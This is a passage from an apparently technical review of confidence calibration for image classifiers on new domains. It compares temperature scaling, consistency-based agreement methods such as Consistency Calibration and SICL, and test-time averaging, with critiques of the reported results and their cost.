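On each dataset, a better estimate of accuracy gave better calibration. If consistency helps to choose a temperature, it presumably does so by improving this estimate. But in Kalita and Singh's test on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, replacing confidence with consistency made the estimate worse.

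### Using images from the new domain

Penso's setting is easier than Choi and colleagues' because unlabelled images from the new domain are available before calibration. These images can show that photographs need less correction than sketches, but they don't guarantee a good temperature. Penso also tested TransCal, which gives more weight to source images that resemble the new domain. With one type of adapted network, TransCal's average temperature on the nine Office-Home tasks was 1.57, compared with 2.50 for Penso's method and 2.86 for a temperature fitted with labels. On the task of moving from product pictures to clip art, TransCal's temperature was 0.96, which slightly raised confidence, while the temperature fitted with labels was 3.49.

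Another approach uses the confidence of a model that is already well calibrated. *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (Liang, Liang et al., 2026) studies versions of CLIP that adapt to each test image. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with written descriptions of the classes. The usual adaptation method, test-time prompt tuning, creates up to 64 views of the image and adjusts the descriptions so that the average prediction over the most certain views becomes more certain. This raises accuracy slightly but makes the model overconfident.

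Their correction, CoTS, fits a separate temperature for each test image. It minimises the squared difference between the tuned model's scaled confidence and the original CLIP's confidence, averaged over the selected views. Like Choi and colleagues, they scale one prediction to match another that stays fixed, but their fixed prediction comes from a separate, usually better calibrated model instead of from the same network after a disturbance.

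On 11 ordinary datasets, CoTS reduced the average ECE of prompt-tuned CLIP from 11.30% to 4.28%. The original CLIP had an average ECE of 4.33%, so CoTS mostly restored the calibration that tuning had lost. It also kept the tuned model's accuracy of 65.2%, compared with 64.0% for the original. On Caltech101, where the original CLIP was less well calibrated than the tuned model, CoTS raised ECE from 4.36% to 6.13%. The method depends on the original model being well calibrated on the new images, which a tester can't confirm without labels.

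Liang and colleagues also tested a version that scales each view's prediction with the fitted temperature and then averages the results. On four variants of ImageNet, including sketches and other artistic renditions, this version raised accuracy from 60.7% to 63.0% and lowered ECE from 11.90% to 5.38%. The averaging and the temperature both contribute to these gains, so the gains don't isolate the effect of matching confidence.

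In FRAP, Li and colleagues use the same idea in the opposite direction. To correct CLIP's underconfidence, they fit its temperature so that its probabilities match the classifier's. If the classifier is confidently wrong, this can make CLIP overconfident too.

When every pixel in an image needs a label, one temperature may be too crude. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DA-Cal*, train a small network to give each pixel its own temperature. Their training signal comes from pseudo-labels, the labels that a network predicts for unlabelled images and then learns from. A hard pseudo-label is the predicted class, and a soft one is the full set of probabilities. They argue that with perfect calibration, both kinds should give the same expected training loss, so a drop in performance with soft labels is a sign of miscalibration.

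The argument has a gap, because the two losses match if the hard label is drawn at random according to the calibrated probabilities, but self-training always takes the most probable class. Suppose the calibrated probabilities are (0.6, 0.4) and the network in training predicts (0.8, 0.2). The loss is 0.78 with the soft label and 0.22 with the hard label. Soft labels can therefore perform differently from hard labels even when calibration is perfect. The researchers report better calibration and segmentation on the new domains, but this theory doesn't fully explain why.

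### Limits of a single temperature

Newer classifiers may need the opposite correction to the one Choi and colleagues' method usually makes. ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, for example, were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet images in Hekler and colleagues' tests. If changing the style of an image lowers their confidence further, the consistency penalties will raise the temperature anyway. This could help on a distant domain where these models are overconfident, but on a mild shift it could make them more underconfident.

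The same unseen domain can also need very different corrections for different networks, so the domain alone is a poor guide to how much correction a network needs. With a temperature fitted on source data, Choi and colleagues' network had an ECE of only 1.13% on MNIST. Dong and colleagues trained another network on two other digit collections and calibrated it to an ECE of 1.54% on the source domains, but its ECE on MNIST was 16.2%. The networks, training data and calibration methods all differed, so these results don't show which difference caused the gap.

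The best correction can change within one stream of images. Nam and colleagues passed images with 15 kinds of corruption through a fixed network. The ECE was about 20% on both the first and the last thousand images, but the reliability diagrams were very different. When a network kept adapting to images with the same kind of noise, its calibration error tripled because it grew more overconfident. A temperature fitted at the start would have fit less and less well.

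*Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) calculates a temperature for each image from the margin in its original logits, and its tests include ImageNet-Sketch. It also lists results for a method called CTS, but this is a class-based method from 2021, not consistency-guided scaling. A temperature based only on the margin would be the same for a photograph and a sketch with equal margins, so correcting them differently would require other information.

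It is also unsettled outside image classification whether consistency can supply that information. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of systems that locate objects in images from new domains, lists as an open question whether agreement between views or models can replace calibration when there are no labels.

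## Experiments that replace confidence with agreement

A tester can also skip temperature scaling and use agreement as the confidence. If 17 of 20 versions of a sketch get the label "dog", the prediction is "dog" with a confidence of 0.85, regardless of the softmax output. This corrects the confidence separately for each image. For this to work, predictions with 85% agreement have to be right 85% of the time.

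Two methods replace a classifier's confidence with the agreement among its predictions when changes are applied. Consistency Calibration (2024) uses labelled images from the same source as the test data to tune the strength of the changes. Style Invariance as a Correctness Likelihood (SICL, December 2025) is used on corrupted images while the network is still adapting to them.

### Counting votes among altered images

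In Consistency Calibration, Tao and colleagues set the probability of class $k$ to the share of $V$ altered copies that the classifier assigns to that class:

$$p'_k = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}^{(v)} = k\right]$$

The predicted class is now the most common one among the copies. Unlike temperature scaling, the method can therefore change accuracy.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50 trained on randomly cropped and flipped images, and made 100 copies of each test image. With cropping and flipping alone, the method's ECE was well below that of ordinary confidence. Adding random colour changes lowered it further, and up to a strength of 0.1 the method beat temperature scaling. Beyond that strength, accuracy began to fall and the ECE rose sharply. Also blurring the copies made both accuracy and ECE worse.

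The ECE necessarily varies with the strength of the changes. If they are so weak that no copy changes class, every prediction has a confidence of 1 and the ECE equals the error rate, about 5% for this network. Stronger changes reduce agreement until it roughly matches accuracy, and still stronger ones damage the images so much that the vote no longer reflects how the classifier treats the original. At the best strength, a run with 32 copies per image gave an ECE of 1.1%, compared with 4.3% for ordinary confidence and 1.4% after temperature scaling. Accuracy was 95.25%, slightly above the original 95.05%.

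### Counting votes among noisy logits

Running a classifier 100 times per image takes a lot of computation. The standard version of Consistency Calibration runs the classifier once, then adds random noise to its logits 1,000 times and counts how often each class has the highest logit. Tao and colleagues choose the strength of the noise, and whether it is uniform or Gaussian, to minimise ECE on labelled validation images.

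With two classes and Gaussian noise, the expected agreement has a simple formula. If each logit gets independent noise with standard deviation $\tau$, the difference between the two noise terms has standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\tau$. The original class keeps its lead with probability

$$A = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{2}\,\tau}\right)$$

where $\gamma$ is the margin and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A margin of 5.8 gives a softmax confidence of 0.997. With $\tau = 4$, the agreement is $\Phi(1.03)$, or about 0.85.

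This formula depends only on the margin and the noise level, so a clear photograph and a misread sketch with the same margin of 5.8 both get 0.85. With more classes, the result depends only on the logits and the noise level. The redundancy condition of Kalita and Singh, which has to be tested for altered images, holds here by construction. The noise doesn't depend on the image, so it affects right and wrong predictions with the same logits in the same way. Agreement under logit noise therefore adds no information about correctness beyond the logits.

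With two classes, the method is close to ordinary temperature scaling. The softmax and normal curves have nearly the same shape, so a temperature of $T \approx 0.83\,\tau$ gives the same confidence as a noise level of $\tau$ to within one percentage point at every margin. For example, a noise level of 4 has about the same effect as a temperature of 3.3. Fitting the noise level on labelled source images should therefore have the same weakness on an unseen domain as fitting a temperature on those images.

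The same similarity explains the result of a test with artificial data that Tao and colleagues use to support agreement. They drew points from two overlapping Gaussian clouds, so the true probability of each class was known everywhere. At the best noise strength, agreement among noisy copies of a point differed from the true probability by 0.3 percentage points on average. Averaging the accuracy of points with similar confidence, as the ECE does, gave an error of at least 0.57 points. The two clouds had the same shape, which makes the boundary between the classes a straight line and the true probability a softmax-like function of the distance from it. Agreement is a normal curve of that distance, so one noise level fits every point almost perfectly. Distance from the boundary can't be assumed to determine the true probability for photographs, and the assumption is even less safe for sketches.

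### Results on familiar data

The table gives the ECE in per cent for some of the networks Tao and colleagues tested, using the version with noisy logits. Group calibration is a 2023 method that sorts images into groups and corrects each group.

| Dataset and network | Uncalibrated | Temperature scaling | Group calibration | Consistency Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 4.34 | 1.38 | 1.04 | 0.78 |
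| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet | 3.24 | 0.93 | 1.33 | 0.36 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 17.52 | 5.71 | 3.55 | 1.25 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet | 15.34 | 4.63 | 2.14 | 1.61 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 3.76 | 2.09 | 2.54 | 1.53 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 5.61 | 3.61 | 1.75 | 1.66 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/32 | 6.40 | 3.76 | 1.39 | 1.72 |

The method beat temperature scaling everywhere, although it adds no information to the logits, so the improvement must come from turning the logits into confidence along a different curve. The results with different kinds of noise support this. On CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise gave the ResNet-50 an ECE of 1.33%, nearly the same as temperature scaling, as the two-class calculation would suggest. The 0.78% in the table comes from uniform noise, which can't overturn a margin larger than its own width, so predictions with very large margins keep a confidence of 1 while the others lose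 some. On ImageNet, Gaussian noise did better (1.27% against 2.29% for the ResNet-50 in a separate comparison). On CIFAR-100, both kinds clearly beat temperature scaling, probably because a vote among a hundred noisy logits differs more from a softmax than a vote between two.

Tao and colleagues explain the gain using predictions with confidence above 99%. The correct ones had much larger margins than the wrong ones, but the softmax had mapped both to the same narrow range of confidence. Noise separates the two groups again because it changes predictions with smaller margins more often. As an example, they give a wrong CIFAR-10 prediction with a confidence of 0.997. Temperature scaling lowered the confidence only to 0.903, and agreement lowered it considerably further. However, a single mistake is poor evidence, because any method that lowers confidence improves the score of a wrong prediction.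 With noisy logits, a correct prediction with the same logits would have lost just as much confidence.

The ECE also makes the method look better than it is, because it checks only the predicted class and the noise level was chosen to minimise it on validation data. For the ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the method made the negative log-likelihood, which depends on the probability given to the correct class, 46% worse than no calibration, while temperature scaling improved it slightly. Tao and colleagues attribute the increase to lower confidence on correct predictions. Another likely cause is that a class with no votes gets a probability of exactly zero. If that class is correct, the loss is infinite unless the software replaces the zero with a small number. This may not matter to a user who only needs a confidence for the top class, but the probabilities would badly mislead one who also looks at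 the alternatives.

None of these tests used an unseen domain. In the closest one, the researchers reused the noise level from ordinary ImageNet on ImageNet-LT, a version in which some classes are rare. For most networks, the uncalibrated ECE was almost the same on both datasets, so this hardly tests a shift.

### What changes inside the network could add

Agreement can do more than a temperature if the changes are made before the logits, because their effect on the margin can then differ from image to image. Suppose a change shifts an image's margin $\gamma$ by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation $d$. The expected agreement between two classes is then $\Phi(\gamma/d)$. For a margin of 5.8, agreement is 0.998 if $d$ is 2, but only 0.70 if $d$ is 11.3. If style changes move the logits of sketches much more than those of photographs, agreement would lower confidence on the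 sketches but not on the photographs.

This only helps if predictions that move more are wrong more often at the same margin. Kalita and Singh found almost no such relationship on clean images, but they did find one on noisy images.

Tao and colleagues compared noise at different depths of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, with 32 copies per image. Noise after the fourth block of layers gave the lowest ECE, 0.53%, against 0.73% for the logits. After each of the first three blocks, noise gave an ECE of around 50% and an accuracy of about 10%, which is chance. They conclude that noise in early layers destroys the information needed to recognise an object. But their search must have missed the useful range of noise levels in these layers, because with almost no noise every copy would keep its predicted class and the ECE would be about 5%. The comparison is therefore not evidence against changing style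 in the first block.

### Style agreement in a network that keeps adapting

Nam and colleagues developed SICL for networks that keep adapting to unlabelled test images. These networks grow more overconfident because a common way to adapt them is to make their predictions more certain.

The researchers also have evidence that refitting the temperature as the network changes would not be enough. They measured calibration error separately for an adapting network's right and wrong predictions on increasingly corrupted CIFAR-10 images, and both errors rose. The error is one minus the average confidence for right predictions and the average confidence for wrong ones, so confidence fell on the right predictions and rose on the wrong ones. A temperature moves confidence in the same direction for both groups, so it would improve one at the expense of the other.

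SICL calculates the confidence of each prediction as follows:

1. It adds noise to the image's first-layer style statistics to make 20 versions, and takes the share $A_{\text{style}}$ that keep the original class.
2. It adds noise to the content instead, and takes the share $A_{\text{content}}$ of these versions that keep the original class.
3. It multiplies the style share by a relaxation weight, $\omega = 1 - A_{\text{content}}$.

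The confidence is therefore

$$\hat{p}_{\text{new}} = \left(1 - A_{\text{content}}\right) A_{\text{style}}$$

The predicted class stays the same, so accuracy does too. If 18 of 20 style versions keep the class and 18 of 20 content versions change it, the confidence is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

The weight protects against collapse, a failure in which an adapting network starts to ignore the object. In the extreme case, a network with ten classes labels everything "frog". Its predictions agree across all style versions, so $A_{\text{style}}$ is 1 although only 10% of the predictions are right. The network also labels every content version "frog", so the weight is 0 and the confidence drops to 0. This underestimates the accuracy by 10 points, a much smaller error than the 90-point overestimate without the weight.

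The weight can also harm a healthy network. If strong content noise makes the network choose among ten classes at random, about a tenth of the content versions keep the original class by chance. Confidence then can't exceed about 0.9, even on images that the network almost always gets right. If the network instead tends to call damaged images "frog", it loses most of its confidence on pictures of real frogs. The weight also lowers the confidence of a network that can recognise an object through heavy noise.

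### Tests on corrupted images

Nam and colleagues tested SICL on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with 15 kinds of corruption at the highest severity. They used two ResNets and a vision transformer with up to five adaptation methods. The fixed stream has one kind of corruption for the whole test, while the changing stream switches between kinds after runs of varying length. The table gives the average ECE in per cent.

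| Stream and dataset | Temperature scaling | Dropout | TransCal | PseudoCal | SICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, CIFAR-10 | 21.9 | 13.8 | 44.8 | 13.9 | 7.7 |
| Fixed, CIFAR-100 | 13.8 | 12.8 | 22.6 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| Fixed, ImageNet | 17.4 | 16.7 | 19.6 | 14.8 | 10.7 |
| Changing, CIFAR-10 | 18.3 | 15.9 | 48.1 | 15.4 | 7.1 |
| Changing, CIFAR-100 | 44.4 | 12.4 | 37.3 | 19.5 | 5.5 |
| Changing, ImageNet | 15.4 | 14.9 | 18.6 | 10.9 | 8.4 |
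| Average | 21.9 | 14.4 | 31.8 | 14.7 | 7.7 |

In this comparison, dropout averages 20 predictions, and PseudoCal fits a temperature to mixtures of test images. SICL had the lowest ECE in 63 of 72 combinations of stream, dataset, network and adaptation method. In most of the exceptions, PseudoCal or temperature scaling did better. For instance, with the ResNet-50 and an adaptation method called SAR, PseudoCal had an ECE of 5.2% on the fixed CIFAR-10 stream, while SICL had 7.5%.

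The researchers report that SICL reduces ECE by an average of 13.0 percentage points relative to the mean of the four other methods, but TransCal's poor results inflate that mean. In one CIFAR-10 test, TransCal had an ECE of 56.7% although the network classified 77.1% of images correctly. Overconfidence can account for at most 22.9 points of that error, so TransCal must have made the network severely underconfident. Compared with the best other method in each row of the table, SICL's average advantage is 5.7 points. This is still a large improvement and the best evidence so far that agreement under style changes can serve as a measure of confidence on data unlike the training data.

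It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from style agreement. In separate tests on CIFAR-100, adding noise to both style statistics worked better than changing only one of them or blending the styles of two images. The relaxation weight helped with every adaptation method. But SICL differs from dropout in two ways. It changes style instead of disabling parts of the network, and it counts votes instead of averaging probabilities. Averaging the softmax probabilities over the same 20 style versions would have separated the two effects.

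The test data may also have influenced the settings. Nam and colleagues tuned every method's settings on Gaussian noise, one of the 15 corruptions, and kept them for the other 14. Their list of settings includes a "sensitivity hyperparameter" of 3 for SICL that doesn't appear in the published formulas, so the formulas may not fully describe the tested method. The tests used corrupted photographs but no drawings or paintings.

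### The dispute over content changes

Before adding the relaxation weight, Nam and colleagues compared 20 versions with style noise to 20 with content noise. The calibration error was more than four times as high with content noise, and they concluded that versions must leave the content intact. By contrast, Choi and colleagues tested their penalties separately and found that making predictions consistent under content changes improved calibration.

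The changes differ, since an image of a horse given another horse's content still shows a whole horse, while strong noise may leave nothing recognisable. The two methods also use the predictions differently. When agreement is used as the confidence, any damage to the content that changes predictions lowers the confidence directly. Suppose a network is right on 77% of images, and 75% of its predictions stay the same under style noise but only 15% do under content noise. Average confidence is then 2 points too low with style noise and 62 points too low with content noise. In the temperature method, the altered predictions only raise the temperature, and the log-likelihood on labelled images limits how far it can rise. Overly harsh changes would make the temperature too high, but they wouldn't drive confidence towards zero.

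The fourfold error shows that agreement under very strong content noise is a bad estimate of accuracy. It doesn't show how well milder noise would work, so it doesn't contradict the gain from content consistency.

This doesn't settle the conflict noted earlier over whether to lower confidence when predictions survive content noise or when they change. Collapse may partly explain it. The relaxation weight made the least difference with two adaptation methods that already guard against collapse, so it seems to help mainly networks that have begun to ignore the object. The PACS network had fixed weights and no reason to collapse. The noise in the PACS analysis was also weaker.

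If this is right, a tester needs to know the state of the network before deciding whether stability under content noise is a good sign. A direct test, which neither group reports, would plot one network's accuracy on one unseen domain against its content agreement at several noise levels. In a healthy network, accuracy should rise with agreement under weak noise, and the relationship should flatten once the noise has destroyed the object.

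Milder changes to content can also help raise accuracy. In *Class-Invariant Test-Time Augmentation for Domain Generalization*, Lin, Wu and Zhang (2025) slightly distorted the shapes in each image with 100 random warps and averaged the predictions. On held-out PACS domains, this raised the average accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 80.6% to 81.9%. Their full method, which drops versions with low confidence, raised it to 82.0%. About three quarters of that gain came from sketches, where accuracy rose from 71.1% to 75.5%. Stronger warping lowered accuracy again.

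### Averaging predictions instead of counting votes

Averaging the predicted probabilities keeps information that a vote on the labels loses. Suppose ten versions of one image all get the label "horse" with a probability of 0.55, and ten versions of another all get it with a probability of 0.99. The agreement share is 1 for both images, but the average probabilities are 0.55 and 0.99.

An average prediction also reflects disagreement. If a two-class classifier gives "horse" a probability of 0.9 on one version of an image and 0.2 on another, the average is 0.55. The mean of the two confidences, 0.9 for "horse" and 0.8 for the other class, is 0.85. The confidence of an averaged prediction cannot exceed the mean confidence of the versions, and it is lower whenever their top classes differ. Averaging therefore reduces overconfidence on inconsistent images without a separate measure of disagreement.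 The size of the reduction depends on the changes made to the image, so the averaged confidence isn't guaranteed to be calibrated.

Averaging over altered copies of an image has the better record for ranking correct predictions above wrong ones. In the 2026 comparison by Kalita and Singh, it was the only use of altered copies that beat ordinary confidence on clean images (AUROC 0.939 against 0.920). Bahat and Shakhnarovich also relied on an average in 2020.

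The choice seems to matter less for calibration once the strength is tuned. Tao and colleagues compared the two with noisy logits and found the following ECE values (in per cent), using the better type of noise for each dataset.

| Dataset and network | Average of probabilities | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 1.52 | 1.25 |
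| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet | 1.86 | 1.61 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1.41 | 1.27 |
| ImageNet, Wide-ResNet-50 | 1.70 | 1.57 |

They conclude that votes capture uncertainty better on datasets with many classes. The differences are at most 0.27 points, while either method improves on the uncalibrated CIFAR-100 networks by more than 13 points. Most of the benefit therefore doesn't depend on treating agreement as confidence.

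Dropping versions before averaging could make calibration worse. Lin and colleagues keep only versions whose confidence is above a threshold, and 0.7 worked best for their ResNet-18 on PACS. This helped accuracy, but it removes the uncertain predictions that would have lowered the average confidence. They don't report calibration error, so the effect on overconfidence is unknown.

### Choosing the strength of the changes

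When agreement between predictions is used as the confidence score, the strength of the changes has the same role as the temperature in temperature scaling. Stronger changes lower agreement on every image, and a tester has to find the strength at which average agreement matches accuracy.

For natural images, mild changes have usually worked best. Bahat and Shakhnarovich ranked CIFAR-100 predictions by the confidence on a single altered copy, and scored each ranking on a scale where 100 is perfect. Using the original image scored 85.8, a downward shift of five pixels 82.1, a rotation of three degrees 80.4 and an upside-down copy 55.5. Larger shifts generally did worse. Lin and colleagues found that warping helped only within a narrow range, with hardly any gain at half the best strength and a loss at about twice the best strength. Kalita and Singh used calibration images to choose among five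 strengths for their consistency score, and selected the weakest in 40 of 42 runs. They tested nothing weaker, so a milder change might have worked even better.

The best kind of change also depends on the data. Swapping the red and blue channels lowered the ranking score from 85.8 to 63.4 on CIFAR-100, but only from 68.1 to 67.3 on house numbers, because digits come in any colour. Bahat and Shakhnarovich used labelled images to choose the change and left automatic selection to future work.

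Those labels are not available for an unseen domain. If accuracy falls from 95% on source images to 75% on sketches, a strength chosen on source images will calibrate the sketches only if agreement also falls by about 20 points. Tao and colleagues suggest reusing the changes from the network's training, such as cropping and flipping, instead of choosing a strength. This needs no labels, but a network that has learned to ignore these changes may also repeat its mistakes under them. SICL scales its style noise to the variation within the current test batch, so the strength can adjust to a new domain. The remaining ECE of about 8% on corrupted images suggests that this adjustment is fairly close to the right amount there.

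### The cost of agreement

Ordinary confidence needs one run of the classifier per image. The methods above add the following work.

| Method | Versions per image | Additional work |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency Calibration, noisy logits | 1,000 | Finding the largest of the noisy logits |
| Consistency Calibration, altered images | 100 in the main experiment | 100 full runs |
| SICL | 20 for style, 20 for content | 40 runs of the layers after the first |
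| Averaging by Lin and colleagues | 100 | 100 full runs |
| Averaging by Bahat and Shakhnarovich | 13 to 40 | 13 to 40 full runs |
| Consistency score of Kalita and Singh | 6 | 6 full runs |

The cheapest method is also the one that can't add any information to the logits.

Using fewer versions makes the agreement share less precise. If each version keeps the original class with a probability of 0.8, a share based on 20 versions is typically off by 0.09, and one based on five by 0.18. With five versions, all five agree in a third of cases, which gives the prediction a confidence of 1. With 20 versions, this happens about 1% of the time. Nam and colleagues still found that five style versions were enough to keep the average ECE below 10% on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, and that adding more improved it slightly.
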